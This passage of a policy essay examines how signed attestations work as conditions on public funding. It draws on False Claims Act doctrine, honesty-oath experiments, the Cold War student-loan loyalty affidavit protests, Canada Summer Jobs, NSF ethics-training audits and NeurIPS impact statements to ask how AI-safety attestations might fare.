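Even an honest signer that eventually wins may pay legal fees for years, so q is better understood as the chance of a costly dispute than as the chance of losing in court. Legal uncertainty can also last a long time, as it has with the anti-DEI certifications that agencies now require. As of September 2026, no court had tested the government's arguments about knowledge or materiality in those cases, according to National Law Review's *How the FCA Now Threatens Health Care's DEI Programs* (2026).

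#### Materiality

A false statement must also be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. The leading ruling, the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), widened the Act by establishing that a claim can be fraudulent because it leaves out something important, as well as because it contains something false. But the ruling also limits the Act. According to Mann (2016), *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*, a falsehood must be serious enough that the government really would withhold payment, not just that it would have the right to. The Court did not want the Act to punish "garden-variety breaches of contract or regulatory violations".

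An agency therefore can't make an attestation material just by printing "condition of payment" on the form. If the government pays a claim in full although it knows that the recipient broke a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material, according to Manatt's *False Claims Act*. Suppose an agency learned that five universities had no procedure for halting a training run and kept paying all five. A sixth university that lied about its procedure could cite those payments in its defence, so the agency would have lowered F for everyone who signed later.

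#### Whistleblowers

An agency that never inspects a laboratory may still learn of a false safety attestation, because a whistleblower who sues can keep a share of what the government recovers. That whistleblower might be an engineer who knows that nobody ran the test. Whistleblowers filed about 980 suits in the 2024 fiscal year, nearly 1,300 in 2025, and more than 780 in the first half of 2026.

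These totals probably overstate the risk for AI laboratories. The Justice Department says that "data miners", who search public data for signs of fraud, have filed more than 45% of the suits since fiscal 2024. Their method suits medical billing, where the data can show that a clinic billed for an impossible number of hours. Safety attestations produce no comparable public data, so detecting false ones would depend mainly on insiders.

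Insiders who sue over fraud also take a risk. A former convoy driver in Iraq sued a military contractor over several alleged frauds. The government intervened and settled different claims against the contractor for more than $13 million, so the driver received no share. In 2026 an appeals court ruled that he could not recover his lawyers' fees either. An engineer who heard of this case might decide to keep quiet, which would lower p.

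### Whether signing makes people more honest

So far h, the director's dislike of lying, has been fixed, but signing might itself increase it. In both cases where the invented laboratory did better by lying, it gained $400,000. Signing would have to raise h by more than $400,000 before she chose to run the tests.

In a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on about 21,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their earnings, on which they owed 35% tax. They faced no penalty for under-reporting. Young (2025), in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, reports that a quarter of participants under-reported, and almost a third of those claimed to have earned nothing.

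The oaths raised the share of income that people reported by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the best oath raised it by 8.5 points, according to IESE's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). IESE is the business school of one of the researchers. Young describes a slightly larger effect for the best oath, with lost tax falling from 21% to 11.6%. By either account, more than half of the cheating continued under that oath.

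The wording made a large difference. The most effective oath named the exact task, reporting the final income from the sorting exercise. Eleven of the 21 oaths had no effect, and these were generally vague appeals to character or society, such as "I am an honest person". A university's statement that it is "committed to responsible AI" resembles these, while "we ran this test on this model on 3 May" is closer to the oath that worked best. So clear wording may both lower q and raise h.

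Typing out the oath instead of ticking a box made two of the oaths more effective, including the best one. Oaths placed just before the income report also worked slightly better than those placed earlier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other experiments found smaller or less certain effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven online studies with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. An oath cut the odds of a dishonest report by about a fifth. But when people had also committed to a partner, for example by sharing the winnings, the reduction was only about 5%, which chance could explain. This is a bad sign for attestations, because a person who signs for a laboratory usually feels some loyalty to colleagues who need the grant.

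*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* offered a truth-telling oath to people training for management. The share of dishonest messages in a game fell from 56% to 41%, but the statistical evidence for the overall drop was weak. The oath reduced lies that hurt the other player much more than lies that benefited both.

### The signature at the top of the form

The popular idea that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom turned out to rest on fabricated data. Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported the effect in 2012, based on two small laboratory studies and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. The change seemed to cost nothing, and governments around the world tried to apply it.

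The original researchers then joined two others to test again whether signing at the beginning of a form reduces dishonesty. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 people, which found no benefit. The most direct test repeated the first laboratory study, in which people reported their puzzle earnings on a form that looked like a tax return. The original study, with 101 students, had found that signing first reduced cheating by about one standard deviation, which is very large. With 1,235 people, the effect was close to zero.

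Kristal and colleagues also released the data from the insurance experiment. Data Colada, a blog that investigates published research, found in the data that customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and that nobody had driven more than 50,000. People who write down a mileage by hand often round it, but the new readings showed no rounding at all. Data Colada concluded that someone had produced them with a random number generator, though the data could not show who. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al*, 2021). *Clusterfake*, a later Data Colada post, examined the first laboratory study.

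The failed replication tested where people sign, so it does not prove that signing is useless. Kristal and colleagues say they lack the evidence to compare signing with not signing. But designers of attestations should not expect much from moving the signature box.

### How control affects willing effort

A condition can also make recipients less willing to do what the government wants. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this with a game in which an agent chose how much to do for a principal, at a cost to the agent. The principal could set a minimum beforehand. Most agents did less when the principal set one, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust.

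A minimum still forces the least generous agents to do more, so the principal can gain or lose overall. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier draft, reports that most principals chose not to set a minimum and that those who trusted their agents got more from them on average.

A funding or access condition could reduce safety spending at a laboratory that already does more than the condition requires. Suppose its researchers spend $1.5 million a year on safety tests because they think the work matters, and an agency then demands an attestation that the laboratory spends at least $1 million. If the researchers take this as an insult, or as a sign that $1 million is enough, spending could fall by a third and the laboratory could still truthfully attest. No experiment has shown that AI developers react this way, and some researchers may welcome a requirement that protects their testing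 budget from managers.

### From individuals to institutions

Most of this evidence comes from individuals who played for small sums and signed only for themselves. In an institution, though, the person who signs, the person who knows the facts and the person who benefits may be three different people. When the invented university attested to a stopping procedure that did not exist, the research officer's dislike of lying did not prevent the false statement, because she believed the professor, who never had to sign.

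Incentives also differ within the recipient institution. Suppose a professor's group receives the whole $10 million grant but would bear only a tenth of any loss, and the university would pay the rest. For the professor, F is 3 instead of 30. With the better check and clear wording, he expects to lose $150,000 by lying, while the tests would cost his group $1 million. The university would want him to run the tests, but he decides whether to run them, so the university's own checks on him may matter more than the agency's penalty.

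Institutions may also be less sensitive to an oath or an insult. A company's finance office probably doesn't feel distrusted when it receives another form, and the company's lawyers will estimate p and F more carefully than a player in an online game would. The legal side of the model is therefore a better guide to large companies than the experiments are, though the lawyers may know little about what the engineers did.

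Field evidence that oaths or signatures make people more honest is thin. Zickfeld and colleagues describe earlier field studies of oaths as offering mixed support or none. Kristal and colleagues mention a British local authority that compared signatures at the top and bottom of a form and found no significant difference, and a trial in Guatemala where an extra signature did not increase tax collection. The closest case to a contract condition is a US form for companies that sell to the government, which added a signature at the beginning. The median sales that vendors declared rose, but the report gave no further statistics, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to chance.

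## Refusal and protest

In the model, a recipient refuses when its outside option is worth more than signing. Some recipients also refuse publicly, hoping to make the government drop the condition for everyone. The best-documented protest of this kind was by American colleges that turned down federal student loans between 1958 and 1962 over a Cold War affidavit. Canadian charities and American school systems have protested against attestations more recently, though none of these disputes concerned AI.

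### The University of California oath

The loan affidavit had a precursor in California. In 1949 the regents who govern the University of California required employees to swear that they did not belong to the Communist Party. Many professors objected that the university was judging them by their politics instead of their work. In August 1950 the regents dismissed 31 academics who still refused to sign, although nobody had shown that any of them was a Communist. The psychologist Edward Tolman and others sued. The regents dropped the oath in 1951, and a year later the California Supreme Court ordered the university to take the dismissed professors back. The court held that the state had already set an oath for public employees and that the university could not add its own. It did not base its decision on academic freedom. These professors risked their salaries, whereas the colleges that later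 refused the loan affidavit risked money meant for their students.

### What student borrowers had to sign

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress wanted more Americans to study science, engineering and foreign languages. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 (NDEA) created the first federal loan programme for college students. Each college ran its own loan fund, and the government added nine dollars for every dollar the college put in. According to Maher's conference paper *Divided by Loyalty*, Senator Karl Mundt inserted a loyalty section in the last minutes of the Senate's deliberations, and the senators accepted it without debate.

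A student had to sign two statements before borrowing. The first was an oath of allegiance to the United States and its Constitution. The second, the disclaimer affidavit, stated that the student did not believe in, belong to or support any organisation that believed in or taught the overthrow of the government by force or illegal means. Most college presidents could accept the oath, so the protest concentrated on the affidavit, which was largely an attestation of belief. Critics complained that nobody could define "belief" or "support".

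Supporters thought it reasonable to ask students who benefited from a national defence programme to affirm that they opposed treason. Senator Strom Thurmond rejected the charge that the section enforced conformity, because no student had to take a loan. His argument could be made for almost any condition on a public benefit. It is sound for a student who can pay the fees some other way, but refusing to sign might force a student who can't to leave college.

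### The case against the affidavit

John F. Kennedy, then a senator, led the effort to repeal the section. He wrote that it was a barrier to prospective students and "distasteful, humiliating, and unworkable" for those who had to administer it. He also called it "worse than futile", according to The Harvard Crimson's *NDEA Loyalty Provisions Brought Fruitless Battle For Educators Since 1958*. Subversives could still take the money, while loyal students who resented the question stayed away.

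Katharine McBride, the president of Bryn Mawr College, made a similar argument to a Senate subcommittee in April 1959. She said conscientious students would refuse the loans on principle, while disloyal ones "would not hesitate" to sign. Likewise, in the invented example of the two laboratories, the director who dislikes lying takes the foundation's smaller grant and the other signs falsely. McBride and Kennedy gave no figures for either kind of student, so their claim rested on common sense about who would object to signing.

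McBride also argued that each college was responsible for the affidavit because it held and administered its own loan fund. "The institution itself is responsible", Bryn Mawr College's *A Test of Loyalty* quotes her. A college that collected the affidavits would be telling its students that it distrusted them, and she thought this would harm the whole student body more than losing the loans.

Yale's president, A. Whitney Griswold, disliked asking for such statements from young people at the start of their education because it showed a "lack of confidence" in them. Harvard's president, Nathan Pusey, gave the longest list of reasons. He called the affidavit superfluous because borrowers already swore allegiance, ineffective because it would not stop the people it was meant to catch, and discriminatory because it singled out students, and the neediest ones. Physics Today's *Loyalty Affidavit*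 reported a related complaint that farmers, business people and labour leaders did not have to file one when they dealt with federal agencies.

Pusey also objected more broadly, writing that the affidavit replaced persuasion with "an implied threat of coercion" in the realm of ideas and let the government interfere in matters that belonged to the colleges. Many educators expected the NDEA to become the model for later federal aid, so they worried about the precedent even where the loans were small.

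### From protest to withdrawal

Small colleges refused first. Bryn Mawr's trustees approved its refusal in December 1958, and its neighbours Haverford and Swarthmore, both founded by Quakers, also stayed out. *The NDEA, Loyalty, and Community*, John Botti's dissertation on Swarthmore and Haverford, credits them with setting much of the early example, although Harvard and Yale later became better known for the protest.

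Harvard at first accepted the money under protest. Pusey praised the motives of the Act but called the loyalty section "odious". In the spring of 1959, even the Graduate School of Education, which needed the loans most because future teachers could have part of their debt forgiven, only narrowly supported his decision to accept. That summer Kennedy's repeal bill failed. Professors had also begun to complain about Harvard's criticising the affidavit while benefiting from the funds. On 18 November the Harvard Corporation, the university's governing board, rejected its $357,873 federal allocation, and Yale withdrew the same day. Pusey explained that while Congress was still considering repeal, Harvard did not want to do anything that might look like approval, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Corporation Vote Rejects NDEA Student Loan Funds*.

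Time reported that Harvard, Yale and Oberlin College returned a total of about $476,000 that month, and that at least 13 other institutions had already left or stayed out.

Vassar, then a women's college in New York State, changed its position more slowly. In June 1959 its faculty passed a resolution deploring the affidavit and calling for its repeal. The trustees kept offering the loans because they considered signing a matter of individual conscience. Students who did not want to sign could apply for a college loan instead. President Sarah Blanding defended this policy in the student newspaper in January 1960 but promised to reopen the question if Congress kept the affidavit. Two months later, according to Vassar College, 600 students signed a petition asking the college to leave the loan program. The trustees gave Congress until 30 June to act, and Vassar withdrew after Congress missed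 the deadline.

Vassar's first policy deserves more credit than it usually gets. It let each woman decide for herself, and the college's own loans gave those who refused an alternative. Its political weakness was that as long as Vassar took the money, Congress could assume the college would put up with the condition.

### How many colleges refused

Accounts of the protest give very different totals. *Divided by Loyalty* (Maher 2016), a journal article, counts 32 colleges and universities that refused to take part or withdrew between 1958 and 1962. President Kennedy gave the same number when he signed the repeal. Maher's conference paper of the same title adds 166 institutions that protested publicly while reluctantly taking part.

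Vassar College's online chronology states instead that 153 colleges and universities "had withdrawn". Bryn Mawr's history is vaguer, stating that more than 150 institutions followed its "example of dissent". The number 153 seems to come from a 1962 list by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), where it described institutions that protested. The list, titled "Disclaimer Affidavit: Non-Participating and Disapproving Colleges and Universities", combined institutions that refused to participate with those that only disapproved, so its total could be mistaken for the number that refused. More than a hundred of the institutions listed had protested without refusing.

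Events after repeal also fit the smaller count of 32. By late December 1962, *Science* reported that 17 of the colleges that had stayed out were back. If 153 had left, 17 would be surprisingly few, since repeal gave the colleges what they wanted. The best count is therefore 32 refusals and well over a hundred protests without refusal. The gap between 153 and 166 may only reflect different dates or definitions.

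Even the larger group was a fraction of American higher education. In late 1960 the American Council on Education sent 1,200 questionnaires to colleges about the Act. About half replied, favouring repeal by three to one, with 178 opposed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Affidavit Downed* (1960). Colleges with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply. But most colleges that disliked the affidavit evidently kept offering the loans.

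### Who could afford to refuse

The government's nine-to-one match made refusal expensive, because a college that gave up federal money needed ten times as much of its own to lend the same amount. Harvard could come close to lending that much. Before it withdrew, it had promised to match the federal award of any deserving applicant who would not sign. The Harvard Crimson noted at the time that not all schools were so well off, and in 1961 its editors described Harvard as one of the few institutions "still wealthy enough to defy Congress on this kind of issue".

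Harvard nevertheless felt the cost after two years. Braiterman's *NDEA Grants Ignite Debate Over Cold War Loyalty* quotes Pusey as saying in 1961, "We're a little worried now." He asked the faculty to reconsider, but it voted unanimously to stay out. Students from the time later remembered the boycott as mainly a faculty concern. One former editor of the *Crimson* recalled that students took to the streets over a plan to stop printing their diplomas in Latin. He thought student loans mattered less to his classmates than they do to students now.

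Some colleges gave up very little money by refusing. Amherst's trustees rejected a grant of $1,340, and The Harvard Crimson's *Misguided Patriotism* accused them of "mouthing platitudes on academic freedom". Their objection may still have been sincere, but Congress had little reason to notice such a small loss.

Colleges that refused funds over the affidavit also chose which federal money to turn down. Bryn Mawr applied for some graduate loans but kept undergraduates out of the programme, because it thought the requirement would affect fewer graduate students. Harvard continued to administer NSF fellowships, which had required much the same affidavit since 1950. The Harvard Crimson's *NSF and the Affidavit* (1959) called that decision wise but found that its grounds conflicted with Harvard's own rationale. Giving up every federal benefit with an affidavit attached would have been more consistent,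 but it would have hurt a university's young scientists.

Nobody seems to have counted the students who went without a loan because their college refused to take part. Harvard's figures give a rough idea of the money involved. It received $240,000 in the autumn after repeal and about $350,000 in 1963, and it requested $1 million for 1964. Its own loan programme had grown a great deal during the boycott, so most of its needy students probably borrowed from the university instead. Students at a poorer college that refused on principle would have had less chance of doing so, and they would have had no vote in the decision.

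### How the affidavit ended

Kennedy's first repeal bill failed in 1959, when the Senate sent it back to committee by 49 votes to 42. President Eisenhower also wanted the affidavit removed. The Senate voted for repeal in June 1960, but the House of Representatives never took up the bill. (Bryn Mawr's history and Maher's conference paper date this vote to 1959, but the *Crimson* reported it in 1960, and the debate took place in June of that year.) In October 1961 Kennedy, now president, signed "with extreme reluctance" a two-year extension of the Act that left out his administration's amendments (Kennedy 1961, *Statement by the President Upon Signing an Education Bill*), so the affidavit was still in force after three years of protest.

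By then Congress was already arguing about Edward Yellin, a graduate student in engineering at the University of Illinois. He had earlier left college to work in an Indiana steel mill at the Communist Party's suggestion. When the House Un-American Activities Committee questioned him about this in 1958, he refused to answer on free-speech grounds, and a court convicted him of contempt of Congress. In March 1961 he won an NSF fellowship of $3,800. *In Contempt*, a memoir by Yellin and his wife (Yellin and Yellin, 2022), reports that he told his adviser he could sign the required loyalty statement without hesitation.

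That June a member of the committee attacked the award in Congress. NSF's director, Alan Waterman, testified that the foundation would probably have made the award even if it had known of the conviction, because the law required it to choose fellows "solely on the basis of ability". He asked the Justice Department whether Yellin had committed perjury by signing the affidavit. Meanwhile NSF's lawyer looked for a way to treat a contempt conviction as a lack of ability, but settled on the simpler reason that a fellow who went to prison could not finish the fellowship. Waterman revoked the award by telegram on 21 June, after a White House aide had told the president that NSF had been advised to suspend or withdraw it.

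Yellin's case gave the affidavit's supporters a reason to doubt it, because Congress had required the statement to keep people like him out of federal programmes, and he had signed it and won a fellowship. *Awards of fellowships and scholarships under the National Science Foundation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1961) records that a House committee began hearings on NSF awards on 15 June 1961, a week after the first attack on Yellin. The resulting bill would drop NSF's affidavit and require applicants to list their criminal convictions instead.

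Six scientists, three from Harvard, protested that this would put pressure on students to conform and might exclude a "politically cantankerous but brilliant applicant". They did not yet know that the list would replace the affidavit. When the biochemist John Edsall, one of the six, found out, he told the *Crimson* that he still disliked the bill but preferred it to the affidavit, because having to state one's beliefs was "far more objectionable" than having to state objective facts (Gale, *Six Professors Object To Pending N.S.F. Bill*).

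Separate bills to repeal the student-loan affidavit had failed for years. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Vote Approves Repeal of NDEA*, Senator Wayne Morse attached the repeal to this NSF bill in 1962 while the Senate was rushing through a series of minor measures. The NSF bill had begun with complaints that the agency was too soft on Communists. The House agreed to the repeal, and Kennedy signed the bill on 16 October.

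The colleges did not get everything they wanted. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-835* (1962) still required students to swear allegiance. Applicants for graduate fellowships had to disclose crimes and pending charges, and the government could revoke a fellowship if it decided that the award was not "in the best interests of the United States". Members of a Communist organisation that had registered with the government, or was under a final order to do so, faced up to five years in prison if they knowingly applied for the money. The law now punished membership, which a prosecutor could try to prove, and students no longer had to say what they believed.

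Most of the protesters accepted the replacement. Griswold called it "a long step in the right direction" and immediately announced that Yale would return (Paisner, *Yale Decides to Rejoin NDEA Loan Program*, 1962). Princeton and Oberlin waited for faculty meetings, and Swarthmore reconvened the committee that had recommended refusal in 1958. Oberlin and Colby College in Maine had rejoined by the end of November (The Harvard Crimson, *Oberlin, Colby Rejoin NDEA*, 1962). Others still objected to singling out students. A year later, the AAUP chapter at the University of Kansas passed a resolution against the replacement, which left the officials who made the awards to weigh criminal records and group membership (University Daily Kansan, *AAUP Rebukes Loyalty Promise*, 1963).

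Yellin gained nothing from repeal. He found a new fellowship at Johns Hopkins University, funded by the National Institutes of Health. In August 1962 FBI director J. Edgar Hoover arranged for officials to warn the health secretary that Yellin should not receive government funds, and Yellin lost that money too, although no affidavit was involved. The Supreme Court later overturned his conviction.

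It is hard to say how much the boycott achieved. The colleges kept the issue alive, gave Kennedy witnesses and persuaded the Senate once. But they never persuaded the House on their own, and by 1961 the *Crimson* was calling their campaign fruitless. The Yellin affair and a hurried Senate session made repeal possible, though Morse might have had no repeal to attach without the colleges' several years of argument.

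### Canada Summer Jobs

The Canadian government faced a similar protest over a funding attestation in 2018 and changed the wording within a year. Canada Summer Jobs pays part of the wages when charities, public bodies and small businesses hire students for the summer. After complaints that the programme had funded work by anti-abortion groups, the government required employers applying for 2018 to attest that both the job and the organisation's "core mandate" respected human rights in Canada, including the values underlying the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and "reproductive rights".

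The government's reason was that public money should not pay students to campaign against other people's legal rights, and that an employer who wanted to do that could use its own money. Many churches and religious charities replied that they only wanted students to run day camps or soup kitchens, and they believed the form required them to endorse abortion to get funding. Officials published guidance explaining that "core mandate" meant an organisation's main activities, not its beliefs. But applicants still had to sign the original sentence, and some thought the guidance did not change its meaning.

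Some employers crossed out the words they objected to or sent their own statement. The government treated such applications as incomplete, and turned down more than 1,500 applications over the attestation. An employer could request several students in one application. Because the programme had a fixed budget, the government could give the money to other employers, so students as a group may have lost few jobs. But a camp that depended on the subsidy could have lost all its staff.

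For 2019 the government asked employers to attest that they would not use the funding "to undermine or restrict the exercise of rights legally protected in Canada". It also listed activities it would not fund, such as work that restricted access to reproductive health services. A church that opposed abortion could now sign truthfully if the student it hired only ran a day camp. The change preserved the government's original aim, because anti-abortion groups still could not use the money for their campaigns.

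The new wording was also easier to check, because officials with doubts about an employer could ask what the student did all summer instead of judging whether a church's core mandate respected a list of values. Disagreement over who qualified continued, however. In 2021 the Federal Court found that officials had treated Redeemer University, a Christian institution in Ontario, unfairly by rejecting its 2019 application without giving it a proper chance to answer their concerns about discrimination.

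### The school certification of 2025

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. American states have long given the Education Department written assurances that their schools comply with Title VI. On 3 April 2025 the department demanded a new certification from every state education agency and told them to collect certifications from their school districts. Signers would be accepting the department's view that certain DEI practices broke the law. The department gave states ten days to respond and later extended the deadline to 24 April.

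States that refused to sign risked losing Title I funding, which pays for extra help in schools with many poor children. Signing also carried a risk, because the department warned that a false certification could bring claims under the False Claims Act. The department argued that it was only asking recipients to confirm that they obeyed existing civil-rights law, but there was disagreement about which DEI practices were illegal.

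New York refused within days. The state wrote that it had already certified its compliance with Title VI several times and knew of no law that prohibited the principles of DEI. Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota also pointed the department to assurances they had already given. Because these states had already promised to comply with Title VI, they could decline to adopt the department's reading of it without appearing to want to discriminate.

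On 25 April, 19 states that had refused the demand sued to stop it, so at least 19 refused. Signers are harder to count, because a state could affirm that it obeyed Title VI without accepting the department's interpretation. New Hampshire and Puerto Rico were among those that agreed to certify. A count would be weak evidence of what happened in schools, since a state agency could sign for reasons unrelated to what its teachers did.

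Before the states sued, teachers' unions and civil-rights groups had already won rulings against the department in separate cases, issued on the day of the deadline by federal judges in New Hampshire, Maryland and Washington, DC. In Washington, Judge Dabney Friedrich blocked the certification because it threatened serious penalties without making clear which practices it forbade. In August, Judge Stephanie Gallagher in Maryland struck down both the certification and an earlier letter setting out the department's views, because the department had not followed the procedures the law requires for such rules. She did not decide whether the policy was good or bad. The department appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2026.

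The refusing states do not appear to have lost money over the certification itself. The judges ruled just as the deadline passed, before the department had time to cut off anyone's funding. If they had taken another six months, poor pupils could have borne much of the harm from their states' refusal. Executive Order 14173, which requires a similar certification from contractors and grant recipients, is being litigated separately.

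### Why some refusals worked

The American states had an advantage over the colleges of 1959 because their schools already received federal money. The department had to act to stop the payments, and judges could block those actions. A college that rejected the loan affidavit received no loan funds. Delay therefore did the government no harm, but the college's losses grew each year, which is why Pusey was worried by 1961.

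Most benefits that could depend on an AI safety attestation resemble the student loans in this respect. A university group applies for a limited number of chip-hours for a limited period, and if it won't sign, the hours go to someone else. A developer with an existing government contract is in a better position to object to a new term, since the agency may rely on its model and would have to replace it.

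Help from people in power also mattered. The colleges had the support of a senator who became president, and the school systems had unions and state attorneys general who could sue quickly. The Canadian employers objected to a form that the government could rewrite without asking a legislature. An isolated research group that objected to a safety attestation would probably have none of these advantages, although a national association of universities might.

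The wording helped the protesters in all three later disputes because students, churches and states could each claim that the government wanted them to endorse an opinion. In 1962 and 2019, governments responded by asking about facts or acts instead. Edsall disliked both versions but found the factual one easier to accept. A laboratory that had to declare that AI threatens humanity could make the same complaint as a student in 1959. It would have a harder time persuading the public that stating the date of a safety test violated its conscience. It could still object that the test was useless or too expensive, but the agency could settle that ordinary policy disagreement by changing the test.

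## Signing and changing little

Most recipients that dislike a condition sign anyway. For every college that refused the Cold War loan affidavit, about five protested and kept offering the loans. Recipients don't have to lie to sign, because they can often make the statement true at little cost. In the invented example, honest compliance cost the laboratory $1 million because it had to attest that it ran safety tests. If it had only needed to attest to having "a testing policy", an employee could have written one in an afternoon. The director could then have signed truthfully, and an inspector would have found the policy in the files, but the laboratory might still have run no tests. This is minimal compliance, which means meeting the wording of a condition while changing practice as little as possible.

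The evidence on how often signers change little is uneven. Inspectors checked American universities' certifications about ethics training, and researchers analysed every impact statement that a large AI conference published in 2020. There seems to be no comparable check of the attestation about secure software.

### Training in responsible research

NSF's ethics-training certification took effect in 2010. The training covers subjects such as plagiarism and data handling. Each university must name someone to oversee the training and must verify that the people NSF pays have taken it. Congress had expected NSF to give universities written guidelines or templates so that everyone could verify compliance, but by 2017 NSF had not written any.

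In 2013 NSF's inspector general, whose office audits the agency, asked 53 institutions for their training plans and records. Staff had drawn 200 institutions at random from those that requested NSF money that year, then used their judgement to choose 53 with a mix of sizes and locations. They also sought interviews with a senior administrator, the person in charge of the training and people who had taken it. Five community colleges had no plan, but the office left them out because they received only education grants, which NSF's rule did not cover.

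The NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Review of Institutions' Implementation of NSF's Responsible Conduct of Research Requirements* (2017) found that 11 of the remaining 48 institutions had no plan. Nine of the 11 were among the sample's 17 small institutions. Several explained that they rarely received NSF grants, but six of the 11 had together won 86 awards in four years. NSF requires the certification with every research proposal, so these six had presumably certified plans that did not exist.

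The office's letter prompted eight of the 11 to write a plan, which three years of certifications had not done. Of the other three, one had drafted a plan but never adopted it, one declined to hand its plan over, and one decided on training case by case. Among the 45 institutions that ended up with a plan, 8 could not tell whether their students were receiving the training. Staff chose the sample partly by judgement, so these figures are not national rates.

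The training was often thin. At 34 of 47 institutions, trainees could do all or most of it online. One institution only required people to read an introductory booklet, another left training to each professor, and some counted ordinary laboratory-safety training. The inspectors thought such approaches did little to educate anyone, but they had no basis for calling even the booklet insufficient, because NSF had never defined "appropriate training".

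Trainees who had only online courses complained that the advice was common sense or irrelevant to their research, and that they could not discuss real cases. About 65% of those who expressed a preference wanted interactive teaching. But at one university that let people choose, only 5% took the course in person. Most students met the requirement online, much as their universities had.

The rule also left gaps in timing and coverage. At half of the 44 institutions with data, students could start research before taking the training. One graduate student worked on an NSF grant for nearly two semesters before taking it, and in that time plagiarised part of a text for the project's annual report. The university's policy gave students a year to take it. Faculty members and lead researchers accounted for 67 of NSF's 70 plagiarism findings in fiscal years 2012 to 2016, but only 7 of 46 institutions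 required faculty to take the training. Faculty may not plagiarise more often than students, since they write most of the proposals, but the rule missed most of the people NSF found plagiarising.

There is little evidence on whether the training changes behaviour. The inspector general cited a 2016 review from Cochrane, a network that pools research findings, which suggested that training on plagiarism worked better than general training in research integrity. One possible reason is that quotation and citation follow fixed rules and software can find copied text. If the same holds for AI, a course on how to run a particular safety test may change behaviour more than a general course on responsibility.

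Most universities' NSF-mandated research integrity plans lacked best practices, according to a study covered in Lab Manager's *Study Finds Most Universities Lack Best Practices in NSF-Mandated Research Integrity Plans*. A West Virginia University researcher who worked on the study said that NSF's policy "relegates research integrity simply to a compliance issue" and that doing the job badly was worse than doing nothing. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, because the study compared written plans with recommended practice and did not measure misconduct.

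Some universities did much more than NSF required. Thirteen of the 47 trained people whom NSF did not fund, and several large ones required the training for every graduate student. One added a class on managing stress, because pressure to publish can lead researchers into bad decisions, and it became the programme's most popular class. The review has no figures from before 2010, so it cannot show how much of this training the certification caused. The missing plans and records were clear failures. Nobody measured whether students in the programme became more honest researchers.

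### Secure software

In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to collect the secure-software attestation, and CISA released its common form two years later. Companies that signed it stated that they built their software in secure environments, used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities and kept track of where outside components came from. These statements are stronger than a certification that a plan exists because they concern conduct. But some of the wording was loose. For example, the form required only a good-faith effort to keep sources of code trustworthy.

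Companies assessed themselves unless they chose to submit an outside assessment. A company that fell short on some practice could say so and submit a plan to fix it, and the agency could then seek permission to keep using the software. This was sensible because it gave an honest company a choice other than lying or losing the customer.

A cybersecurity order that President Biden signed in January 2025 would have written the software attestation form into federal procurement rules and had CISA check a sample of attestations against supporting evidence. The Trump administration retracted the plan for procurement rules, and many in industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Some defence contractors' cybersecurity statements have led to court cases, but there is almost no public record of what supported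 the signatures on the software form.

When the budget office withdrew the mandate in January 2026, Vought called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks. The four-paragraph memorandum gives no figures on costs, completed forms or security breaches. "Unproven" is fair, since the form had been in use for less than two years, but the agency-by-agency approach that replaced it is also unproven. Vought's claim that the form rewarded compliance over real security investment is plausible in light of the NSF case, but he gave no example of a company that had signed and changed nothing.

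The best argument for keeping the mandate is that a company selling to fifteen agencies would have to satisfy one set of requirements instead of fifteen. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that the ad hoc approach will increase uncertainty for sellers. Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the attestation had also created some uncertainty. Both law firms may be right, because a company can be unsure both what a sentence on one form covers and what the next agency will want. Supporters could add that a security team can get money for repairs more easily when an executive has to sign, and that small agencies lack the staff to write good requirements. Neither claim seems to have been studied.

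Parts of the programme survive. Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that require a producer to supply, on request, a "software bill of materials", which lists the components in a product. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, an agency can search these lists to see which of its products contain it, which it could not do with a signed attestation. For cloud services, the list must describe the system that is running.

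Nobody published a comparison of companies that signed the software form with companies that did not, or of signers before and after they signed, so the form's withdrawal does not show that the attestation failed.

### Impact statements at an AI conference

The closest evidence on AI researchers comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2020 its organisers required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Authors stood to lose publication rather than money, although a NeurIPS paper can matter a great deal to a young researcher's career. Authors whose work had no foreseeable application could write that the section did not apply. The conference could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), so a poor statement carried little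 risk.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were no longer than 138 words, and the average was 169, about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". To find authors who had opted out, the researchers counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the other 361. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out, including 45 that they found ambiguous. Engagement depended heavily on the subject:

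| Subject area | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

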